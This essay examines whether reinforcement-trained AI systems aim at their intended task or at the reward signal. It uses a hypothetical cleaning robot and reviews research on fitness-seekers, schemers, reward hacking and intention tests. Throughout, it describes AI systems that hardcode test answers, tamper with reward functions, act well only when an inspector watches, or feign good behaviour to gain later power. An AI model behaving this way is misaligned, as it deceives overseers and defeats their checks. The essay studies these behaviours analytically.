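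Barzdukas and colleagues also tested selection between components in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After 1,500 example transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the character's name. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, though the questions were the same apart from the label. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob.

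The experiment shows that reward training can switch a network between policies it already contains, with large effects on its behavior on inputs it was never trained on. It does not test what happens when two policies earn equal reward, because Alice earned more than Bob on the A questions. Only the proof supports the claim that a small lead grows when two patterns earn equal reward, and it assumes that the components never change.

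That assumption also limits what the toy models can show about aims. They start with components that already have definite behaviour outside training, so training inevitably ends with one of them controlling behaviour. A real network may not divide into such components. Strengthening the robot's detector for dark patches makes the robot better both at cleaning floors and at earning "clean" reports, and nothing in the training rooms pushes the network to develop separate machinery for each. The network's computations could then be fully definite without serving one aim rather than the other. Geodesic suggests that language models may be in a "motivational superposition", in which several competing drives contribute to an action and none of them is the reason for it.

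So the inference holds only in part. Training history leaves a definite mechanism, which may favour one aim even though reward did not. We have to find out for each network whether it does. Knowing the source of the reward does not help, because the robot rewarded by the camera program and its twin rewarded by the inspector have the same weights. Any effect of history on the aim must come from the starting weights, the training rooms and the order of events.

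### Policies that learn to track reward

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's restriction to model-free methods does not achieve its purpose, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that itself learns from reward while it runs.

Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps pulling left. A second network, trained with the same algorithm, has memory and receives a record of its own past rewards, and the reward keeps moving between the levers during training. Once its weights are frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever a few times after a switch, receive nothing, and change to the other one. It has learned a procedure that treats past rewards as evidence about where the next reward will be,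 and acts on that evidence.

This shows that policy gradients can produce a reward-pursuing policy, but not that they usually do. The second network needed rewards among its inputs and a task in which the rewarded action kept changing. The cleaning robot is rewarded every time it cleans the floor, so its training gives it no comparable reason to learn to track reward.

The original question also applies to the lever network. During training, the number it reads always matches the payment it receives. If an engineer feeds it a false "1" after each pull of the empty lever, it will probably keep pulling that lever. An agent that pursued the number would do this, but so would an agent that wanted real payments and trusted its display.

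### Systems that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner doubted that a system would think about reward early enough in training for such thoughts to become established. He asked why a robot tidying a blue room would think "if putting trash away leads to reward, grab it" any more than "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, grab it". Turner no longer defends this argument for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from large amounts of text, including text about AI and reward, so they may reason about reward from the first episode, and training can reinforce that reasoning.

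He gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and then seek reward because it regards itself as a smart AI. Language models are also easier to steer than he expected, so someone who wanted to build a reward-seeker probably could. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

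Suppose a language model controls the cleaning robot. In some early episodes it reasons "the office should be clean", and in others "the grader wants to see a bare floor". Both thoughts lead to the same cleaning and the same reward. Turner's concession implies that training can now strengthen the second thought, but not that this thought will become dominant. In the mixture model, which thought becomes dominant depends on how often each occurs at the start.

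The variety of the training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* (2026) sets out a toy model in which a system can solve each task either by a local skill or by reasoning about what the grader rewards. When there is only one task, the local skill may well become dominant. With many tasks, reward-seeking reasoning can become more common across all of them if it transfers better than the local skills do. In the simulations, greater variety can therefore make up for reward-seeking reasoning being rare at the start. The model assumes that this reasoning helps on average and transfers at least as well as its rivals, which nobody has yet tested in large training runs. Reward-seeking did increase on some coding and alignment tasks over OpenAI's o3 training run, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

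### Why reward hacking does not settle it

Language models often find ways to score well without doing the task. A coding model that can't write the requested function may write one that returns the answers the tests check for. Many people took this "reward hacking" as proof that reward is the target after all.

Turner replies that the term covers two behaviors. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to produce highly rated work, such as hardcoding the test answers. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. His 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and he argues that almost everything observed since is specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

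The distinction is useful, but the number supports less than Turner wants. A system could choose every action because it expects reward and still leave the reward function alone, perhaps because it doesn't consider tampering or because tampering looks risky. Turner admits that researchers have no reliable test for this kind of reward optimization, since different motives can produce identical behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its training text, or wanting reward as a means to something else. A reward-seeker that never tampered also wouldn't count against Turner's own forecast, which is wrong only if a trained system both reliably prefers reward to the task and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

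Pushing dirt under the rug is ambiguous in the same way. The robot may do it to get the report, or because training gave it a habit of removing dark patches from view, which would explain the act without reference to the grader.

### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to combine these competing accounts in one framework. Their basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that affects its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that removing it would change what the AI does. Training selects a pattern if the pattern causes behaviour that increases its own influence.

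To work out what training selects, they draw a graph of causes and effects for an AI that writes code. The AI's actions affect how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives, and those two together determine the reward. Reward determines how much influence a pattern will have in *deployment*, when people put the AI to use. That influence has later effects, such as long-term power. A motive is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some point on the graph, and the graph shows whether pursuing that point also increases the pattern's influence in deployment.

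An AI might aim for a high number in the log file where the engineers record rewards. Changing the log doesn't change the reward that the algorithm uses, so an AI that edits the file gains no influence. But if its best available option is to pass the tests, the logged number and the real reward rise together, and training strengthens the motive even though its target is the logged number rather than the real reward.

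Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motives that earn the maximum in this graph. *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that comes after deployment and perform well in training to get there. *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that are each useful in some situations and together earn full reward. If the cleaning robot were a fitness-seeker, it might want "clean" reports. If it were a schemer, it might want eventual control of the building and clean to get installed there. If it were a kludge, its motives might be "bin any dirt in view", "go round chairs" and "stop when the floor looks bare".

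All of these would produce the same perfect record but differ later. The schemer might seize an opportunity that the fitness-seeker ignored, and the kludge might do something useless with a rug. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, the motive the designers intended usually earns slightly less reward than all three, because real rewards contain errors that an honest system doesn't exploit. But the cleaning robot's reports were always right, so wanting clean floors also earns the maximum.

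In the model, which of several equally successful motives forms depends on *implicit priors*, meaning everything apart from success that makes a motive more or less likely to form. Different priors favour different motives. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to store, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. There are many possible long-term goals, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason from a distant goal to the task at hand, so a preference for quick computation favours ready-made habits over scheming.

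Mallen and Shlegeris compare the procedure to Bayesian inference, where evidence multiplies the prior odds. When two motives predict the same behaviour, the evidence multiplies their odds by one, so any preference between them comes from the prior. The framework is therefore good for listing what the robot might want, but it leaves an observer's odds between R_O and R_S unchanged.

Mallen and Shlegeris's model also leaves out much of what Turner emphasised. Suppose a robot tries a clumsy way of cheating early on, receives a low reward, and never tries anything similar again. A subtler way might have received more reward than honest work, but training can't reinforce what the robot doesn't try. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't help much to predict an AI's motives if early accidents like this largely determine them.

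Their use of "motivation" also leaves the main question open. They introduce motives as a class of cognitive patterns, or computations in the network, but then say that describing an AI as having motives is only a way to model its inputs and outputs. In a footnote they add that the definition can fit any behaviour at all, just as Armstrong and Mindermann can fit any policy with a reward for doing whatever that policy does. People could use the model whether they think goals are real inner states or summaries of behaviour. The fact that it contains three rival families is therefore no evidence that a particular robot belongs to one of them.

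### More than one signal

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that "reward" is a loose name for several things a system might pursue, and that the usual arguments for expecting systems to seek reward apply about equally well to the others. This complicates the choice between outcome and signal, which assumes that there is only one signal.

A system might pursue the reward for the whole episode. It might instead pursue the *return* on its current action, which in basic policy gradients determines how strongly training reinforces that action. The return at step t is

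G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A third possibility is that the system wants engineers to choose it for deployment, whatever its reward. Mallen calls this an influence-seeker.

The cleaning robot receives one reward, at the end of the episode. If the discount factor γ is 1, every action's return equals that reward, so pursuing return is the same as pursuing reward. If the engineers also deploy whichever robot has the best record, a robot that aims to be deployed will behave the same way.

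Reinforcement can favour an action that lowers expected reward if engineers change how returns are calculated. Suppose a supervisor adds a bonus of 0.3 to the return of one action, a showy sweep of the broom that lowers the chance of a clean floor and a "clean" report from 100% to 80%. The sweep then has an expected return of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, against 1 for ordinary cleaning, but it reduces the expected reward at the end of the episode from 1 to 0.8. Small mismatches between reinforcement and reward can also arise by accident. PPO, for example, limits how far one update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return brings no more reinforcement.

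Mallen also describes *honest tests*, in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something undesirable. If the robot could understand instructions, the engineers could truthfully tell it that hiding dirt under the rug would earn ten times the usual reward this once, but that they wouldn't deploy a robot that did it.

| What the robot pursues | Bonus for the showy sweep | Honest offer to use the rug |
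|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | Refuses | Uses the bin |
| Reward for the episode | Refuses | Uses the rug |
| Return on the current action | Accepts | Uses the rug |
| Deployment | Refuses, if reports decide deployment | Uses the bin |

The honest offer separates a robot that wants reward from one that wants clean floors, but a robot that wants to be deployed also passes. So if a robot believes that its choice affects its future, choosing the bin over the rug doesn't show that it cares about clean floors. Mallen worries that developers who keep rejecting systems that fail such tests may select for influence-seekers, which have a reason to pass.

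Even "reward for the episode" can mean different things. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning favours systems that care only about the current episode, but that systems that care about what comes after it might survive if the pressure against them is weak. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which in training is the work in one room. In a customer's office there may be no reward at all, and Mallen finds it ambiguous what a reward-seeker would do there, though it might well act as if it were still in training. If the customer later introduces a score, the robot might treat one room, one night's work or the whole cleaning contract as the episode. Its training record is consistent with all three, because every training episode was a single room. But only a robot that treats the whole contract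 as the episode has a reason to accept a bad score tonight for better ones next month.

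## Goals as dispositions

Training leaves the robot with definite weights, but identifying an aim from them requires some account of what an aim is. The simplest account uses only what the robot would do, not what is inside the network. On this account, the robot aims at either the "clean" report or a clean floor, depending on which it would choose if it could have only one. An aim is then a *disposition*, a fact about what the robot would do in a certain situation, whether or not that situation ever occurs.

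### Choosing without representing

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its dispositions, as an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task. The agent doesn't need to represent reward internally or search through plans that might produce it. For example, a robot could run on an enormous table that lists an action for each image it might see. If the table makes it hide the dirt and wipe the lens in rooms with a rug and a smudged lens, the robot is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, even though no row mentions reward.

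This makes the definition easy to apply, but it fits poorly with Turner's prediction that trained agents will not "intrinsically and primarily value" reward. Many people would hesitate to say the table robot values anything. A defender of the dispositional account would answer that valuing reward is just choosing it across a wide enough range of situations.

Some philosophers hold the same view of human desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss Robert Stalnaker's version, in which people desire something if they are disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together from the whole pattern of behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point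 out that this view requires no particular inner structure, and that even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs and desires on this view.

Other versions require more than a disposition to act. On the hedonic theory, desiring a clean floor means being disposed to feel pleasure when the floor seems clean, so a robot that feels nothing has no desires, whatever it does. The behavioural version is the relevant one here because feelings would not help the engineers predict what the robot will do with a rug.

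### What is already true of a frozen robot

A glass can be fragile even if it stays in a cupboard forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object need never do anything to have the dispositions it has. Likewise, if the engineers scrap a frozen robot before it encounters a rug, there is still a fact about whether it would have used the bin or the rug.

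A frozen policy's weights already determine how it would behave if the outcome and the signal diverged. So, as far as its behaviour is concerned, there is a fact about which of the two it aims at even before they diverge, although people sometimes say there isn't.

If an aim is a disposition, then "this robot aims at clean floors" is a testable claim about the robot today. Two frozen copies of the robot have the same aim even if only one works in an office with rugs. However, the account does not guarantee that every robot's dispositions will fit one of the two labels.

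### Guaranteeing the result

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this approach into a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intended to cause a result if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same result. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

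The same test applies to the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot can see what the engineers have guaranteed and prefers to save effort when nothing else is at stake.

| What the engineers guarantee | Outcome-directed robot | Signal-directed robot |
|---|---|---|
| A "clean" report, whatever the state of the floor | Keeps cleaning | Stops |
| A clean floor, with the grader working correctly | Stops | Stops |

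Only the first guarantee separates the two robots. Under the second, the signal-directed robot also stops, because a clean floor leads to the report. By this definition, it did intend to clean the floor, as a means to the report. Ward and colleagues want this result, since a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. The statement "the robot intends to clean the floor" can therefore be true of both robots, so its truth does not establish which one the engineers have.

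In the full definition, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another, π̂. It intentionally caused a set of results Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set would do. U is the agent's *utility*, a number for how good things are by its own standards, and E[U] is the average it expects. The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects such as Alice's car. Using sets also allows for people who act for several reasons at once, such as a donor who would keep the money if only one of those reasons applied.

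The definition can still miss a mixed motive. Suppose the robot values a clean floor at 0.5 and a "clean" report at another 0.5, and the work subtracts 0.3, so cleaning is worth 0.7. If the engineers guarantee only the report, doing nothing is worth 0.5 and the robot keeps cleaning. If they guarantee a clean floor, the report follows, so doing nothing is worth 1 and the robot stops cleaning. By the definition, the robot therefore intends the clean floor and not the report, although it values them equally.

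Engineers do not know the robot's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes a result in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every such change and switches only when it strictly gains. Few trained networks choose the best policy so reliably. A frozen robot has only one policy, so "changing its policy" has to mean acting differently when it observes something different. If an engineer secretly fixes the grader's result, the robot can't respond, so its continued cleaning is no evidence that it aims at clean floors.

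### The two CoinRun agents

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiments date from 2021 and used small networks, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they remain a clear example. The agent got a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

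Placing the coin directly in front of this agent guarantees that it gets the coin, but the agent does not change course, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They conclude that a second agent, trained with coins in many places, did intend to get it, because that agent goes for the coin wherever it is and gives up the run to the end. They haven't checked every set of results that includes the coin, and they claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent. The second agent's detours to distant coins are better evidence of intent than its response to a coin in its path, because touching the coin ended the episode in the original game and so would have stopped any agent that ran into it.

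A small change to the training levels was enough to produce the second kind of agent. In the original experiments, moving the coin in only 2% of them made the failure far less common.

With the coin ruled out, the first agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 runs where it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore fits its behavior better than "go to the wall". The *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward during training, nevertheless gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. On the dispositional account, this has no bearing on the agent's aim, because the critic does not choose the actions.

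### Seven kinds of room out of ten

CoinRun was an easy case because the first agent was fairly consistent. In a maze experiment from the same work, an agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. We can naturally describe this agent as choosing by colour, but many policies will split their choices more evenly.

Suppose the engineers identify ten kinds of divergent situation, such as rugs, smudged lenses and dark corners, and the robot takes the signal in seven of them. Counting by kind, it is 70% signal-directed. But if the other three kinds make up 80% of the divergent situations it meets in deployment, it will take the signal only 20% of the time.

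The method of counting can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second robot takes the signal only in those three common kinds. It is less signal-directed than the first robot when counted by kind (30% to 70%), but more so when counted by frequency (80% to 20%). The count by kind also depends on how finely the kinds are divided. If the engineers split each of the three common kinds into four by floor colour, the first robot's share falls from 70% to about 37% (7 kinds out of 19), though the robot itself hasn't changed.

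Philosophers run into the same problem with ordinary dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where it is struck. This explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. But it is hard to say how much each case should count, or how to compare proportions when there are infinitely many cases.

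Giving equal weight to every image a robot's digital camera could produce would be a bad way to determine the robot's aim. It is possible in principle, because the number of images is finite. But nearly all of them are random specks, so the aim would depend almost entirely on how the robot reacts to visual noise.

It is better to choose weights that suit the engineer's purpose. An engineer who wants to know how often customers will find dirt under their rugs should weight situations by how often they occur. One who is worried about accidents should weight them by the harm that could result, and may find the 20% figure misleading if the seven rare kinds include the only rooms with toxic dirt. Once the engineer has chosen the weights, the robot's dispositions determine the answer, but there is no further fact about whether the robot is really 70% or 20% signal-directed. This indeterminacy is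 real but modest. It affects only the summary of the robot's behaviour, and it disappears for a robot that makes the same choice in all ten kinds of room.

### Different goals, incompetence and false beliefs

Some bad choices show incompetence and not a bad aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a formal way to tell incompetence from the competent pursuit of another goal. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. In one, the path comes from an "agent" heading for some goal, and in the other from a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal. The probability of a path τ on the agent explanation is an average over possible goals R:

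p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · p(R)

The device explanation averages over sets of responses in the same way. In a small grid, the researchers tested an agent that went to the place where its goal used to be, and the agent explanation came out more than 99.9% probable. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, the probability of the agent explanation was only about 7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which is feasible on a grid but quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

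The method separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, but a robot can be both purposeful and mistaken. Suppose it pushes dirt under the rug because it treats covered dirt as gone. By Stalnaker's definition it may still want a clean floor, since its action would produce one if covered dirt were gone. Ward and colleagues illustrate why beliefs matter with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him this way.

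The engineers could test for the false belief by propping up one edge of the rug, so that the robot can see the hidden dirt but the grader's camera can't. A robot that had believed the dirt was gone now has a reason to fetch it, while a robot that wants the report does not. If the robot leaves the dirt there, someone could propose another false belief, such as that dirt in shadow doesn't count, and could keep doing so without end, as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners show.

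The best defence is to require that an attributed belief explain more than one awkward result. A robot that believes shaded dirt doesn't count should also ignore dirt in the shadow of a desk, where the grader's camera can see it. If it cleans carefully there, the belief explains only the choice it was invented to explain, and the better explanation is that the robot aims at the report.

### When the test changes the result

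A test can also interfere with the disposition it is supposed to measure. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three well-known kinds of counterexample to this analysis, and each has a version for the robot.

| Kind of interference | Standard example | Cleaning robot |
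|---|---|---|
| *Fink* (the disposition changes) | A device makes a dead wire live just before anything touches it | Software loads new weights when a rug comes into view |
| *Mask* (something blocks the effect) | Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking | Someone has nailed the rug down |
| *Mimic* (something else produces the effect) | A man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears up any dish that makes it | An operator takes over at the sight of a rug and hides the dirt |

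The American philosopher David Lewis dealt with finks by adding a condition. The object must have some intrinsic property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. For a frozen robot, that property is its weights. The engineers should therefore ask what the robot would do about a rug if it kept its present weights and those weights produced the action. This excludes cases where software swaps the weights or an operator takes over. The engineers can handle the nailed rug by recording what the robot tries to do as well as what happens to the dirt.

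A harder case is a robot that uses the bin when an inspector is in view and the rug at all other times. We could say that it is disposed to use the rug and that the inspector masks this disposition, or that it has two more specific dispositions, one for when it is watched and one for when it is not. Some philosophers prefer the specific description even for the packed glass. That description is more useful here because it predicts what the robot does in both situations. It also makes clear that engineers who test the robot with an inspector in the room are testing only one of its dispositions.

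Tests of language models often change the wording of a request, which can easily change more than the tester intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they repeated the request but added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, their test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused when the user already knew how.

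They suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the remark named C-4, in which case the test changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along, and the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case the test changed its goals. In both cases the weights stayed the same. A natural control would be to mention C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refuses, the guaranteed result does not explain the refusal. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader have to guard against the same problem.

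### Kripke's argument

These difficulties concern which dispositions a system has and how to count them. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper one in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He argued that even if we knew all of a person's dispositions, they would not settle what that person means by a word.

His example is addition. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone now asks me for 68 + 57. I answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" I have always meant a different function, *quus*. It gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If that is what I meant, then I should answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument that follows, which runs roughly like this:

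1. All my past sums fit both plus and quus.
2. If I meant plus, some fact about me made it so. That fact must fix the right answer to every sum, including those I have never done.
3. My past answers are not that fact, by the first premise. Nor is a general rule that I learned, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way.
4. My dispositions are not that fact.
5. Nor is anything else about me, such as a mental image, a special feeling or the greater simplicity of addition.
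6. So there is no fact about me that makes it true that I meant plus.

The sceptic allows me perfect knowledge of my mind and behaviour, past and present, so the conclusion is that what I mean is indeterminate, not that I lack evidence about it. Kripke calls the idea that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable", and looks for a way to keep talking about meaning without facts about what people mean.

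The fourth premise is the one that threatens the dispositional account, and Kripke supports it with three arguments.

The first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that I would die before I finished reading them. I have no disposition to give their sum, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), says that meaning has an "infinitary character", because there are infinitely many truths about how someone who means plus ought to use the word.

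The second problem concerns error. Some people regularly forget to carry, and answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If their dispositions fix what they mean, they mean some function other than addition and compute it perfectly. But we want to say that they mean addition and make mistakes.

The third is that meaning is *normative*, in that it implies something about what a person should do. If I mean plus, I *should* answer 125, whereas a disposition to answer 125 implies only that I *will*.

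### "Clean" and "reported clean"

Kripke's first premise describes the robot's training record, which fits R_O and R_S equally well. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, draw the same parallel for language models, with training data in place of a speaker's past sums. They found that models are nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they trained on but that accuracy collapses on longer ones, which they take to be what the plus and quus problem predicts. But Kripke's argument predicts nothing about accuracy. If the models had added numbers of every length correctly, the sceptic would still have asked what made "plus" mean addition. The collapse is a useful fact about the models' dispositions because it shows that they do not do long sums the way they do short ones.

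The robot's dispositions are finite, but they are enough to tell whether its goal is "clean" or "reported clean". These goals call for different actions in an ordinary office with a rug and a smudged lens, and the frozen robot is already disposed to act in a particular way there. Finitude is a problem only for stranger goals. Call a floor *quclean* if it is smaller than France and clean, or at least as large as France and dirty. The robot would wear out before it finished cleaning a floor as large as France, so every plan there scores 0 if the goal is a clean floor and 1 if the goal is a quclean one. Nothing the robot could do there would favour either goal. This may be a genuine indeterminacy, but engineers don't need to worry about it.

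The serious problem with defining goals as dispositions is accounting for error. Suppose the robot pushes dirt under the rug. It may be aiming at a "clean" report and succeeding, or aiming at a clean floor and making a mistake about rugs, like the person who forgets to carry when adding. If its aim is by definition whatever its dispositions achieve, the second description is ruled out and the robot can't make a systematic mistake. Anyone who wants to allow for mistakes must say which dispositions count as mistakes without assuming what the robot is aiming at.

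Normativity matters less. The engineers can say that the robot *should* have used the bin, but that "should" comes from their wishes and applies equally to a robot that aims at the report. For the robot to have a goal of its own, there only needs to be a difference between success and failure by its own standard. Several philosophers deny that even human meaning involves more than that. But this weaker requirement brings back the problem of error, because something counts as a standard only if the robot can fail to meet it.

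### Replies to Kripke

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that an answer counts as right if it survives a community's practice of correcting one another's answers. Barman and colleagues note that this fits people better than models, which are tested against a fixed list of answers and take no part in the practice. In the robot's case, the proposal explains what the engineers mean by "clean" but not how the robot could be aiming at that.

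Simon Blackburn answers the argument from finitude by pointing out that ordinary dispositions are also unlimited. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near the star Alpha Centauri, though it would decay before it got there. Likewise, I might be disposed to give the sum of numbers too long for me to read. Boghossian objects that the glass could be at Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas I would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that I could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that I have the potential to be world champion.

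The robot on its enormous floor is more like the glass. With a better battery and stronger wheels, the same network could go on cleaning for centuries, so engineers can ask what it would do. That question has no definite answer for a task that requires a larger network, because nothing about the present robot determines what the extra weights would be.

Other replies try to solve the problem of error by *idealising*, or counting only what someone would do in good conditions. Jared Warren proposes that I mean addition if I reliably give the sum in normal situations, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion is interfering with my thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person could fit this description and still mean some variant of quus, while getting its answers wrong. Excluding every such variant seems to require adding that the person means addition, which is what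 the account was supposed to explain. Warren could answer that his account defines what it is to mean addition, so no one could fit the description and mean something else. The dispute would then be over whether the definition is a good one.

A definition of this kind helps in the robot's case, because the engineers can describe good conditions without mentioning goals: a full battery, enough light, undamaged sensors and working memory. If the robot uses the rug only when its battery is low, they can treat that as a malfunction. But a rug does not interfere with the robot's functioning, so a robot that uses the rug in good conditions counts as aiming at the report unless the engineers call rugs abnormal. They could justify that only by assuming that the robot actually aims at clean floors.

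*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) gives a reason to doubt that the robot is disposed to clean properly and that a blind spot for rugs masks the disposition. The paper rejects the corresponding reply to Kripke, arguing that some of the dispositions that lead people into error are intrinsic and fairly permanent, unlike the removable packing around a glass. This objection is even stronger against a frozen robot, whose blind spot is fixed in its weights. *Rule-following, ideal conditions and finkish dispositions* (Guardo, 2012) also draws on Lewis's work on dispositions, and concludes that the ideal dispositions these accounts rely on do not exist. The engineers may have good reasons to describe a robot as having a goal and a blind spot, but those reasons will have to come from something other than its dispositions, perhaps from how its network is organised.

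In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis instead relies on the idea that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Green things resemble one another more than things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. Adding is always doing the same kind of thing, but quadding means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, so it is "worse by a disjunction" and harder to intend. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, naturalness is a further constraint besides fit with the data, so it helps to choose between interpretations that fit the person's behaviour equally well.

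This easily rules out quclean, whose requirements change once an area reaches the size of France. It also rules out the goal "do whatever this policy does", because the actions that satisfy that goal have little else in common. Armstrong and Mindermann could not exclude this goal by program length. It does not rule out the combination of a goal of dirty floors and a planner that always picks the worst plan, since dirtiness is about as natural as cleanliness.

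Critics doubt that the same notion of naturalness can apply to both colours and mathematical functions. They also object that people know directly what they mean by "plus", without working out which function is more natural. The second objection doesn't apply to the robot, because nobody credits it with special knowledge of its own aims.

Lewis's proposal rules out the bizarre candidates, but it helps least in choosing between "clean" and "reported clean", the two goals the engineers were worried about. Neither is a disjunction or has an arbitrary exception, so naturalness rules out neither. Perhaps being clean is more natural than being reported clean, as being gold is more natural than looking like gold. But a floor can be dirty with dust, coffee or paper clips, while the report is a single word in the grader's output, so one could equally argue that the report is the more unified target.

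## Goals as inner states or as descriptions of behaviour

A robot that wants a clean floor but has a blind spot for rugs may treat every rug the same way as a robot that wants a "clean" report. Any difference between them may lie inside their networks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that there is a goal there to find. *Goal realism* is their term for the view that a goal is something inside an AI that explains its behaviour. They defend the opposite view, *goal reductionism*, which treats talk of goals as a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On their account, training gives an AI many habits, each active in certain situations. People may find it convenient to summarise these existing habits as the pursuit of a goal, and a self-aware AI might do the same.

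### Counting goals

Belrose and Pope were criticising an argument that trained AIs will probably be schemers, which behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. On this argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

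The same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn addition. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 sums get most of the others wrong, yet the network learned to do sums it had never seen. So the number of possible results is a poor guide to which one training will produce. This also counts against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random from the training-compatible set. Critics of the essay answer that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions. Such a count correctly predicts that networks learn to add, but may still favour schemers.

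Someone might also reply that counting works for goals even though it fails for behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that we may treat possibilities as equally likely only for the most basic variables, the ones that explain the others. So if an AI's goal explains its behaviour, and not the other way round, we could still count goals. Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant to block this reply, so a goal realist can reject the counting argument too.

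### The case against inner goals

The case has three premises:

1. Two AIs cannot have different goals unless they would behave differently in some possible situation. This suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals, and that talk of goals summarises it.
2. Training does not produce networks with a separate part that stores the goal.
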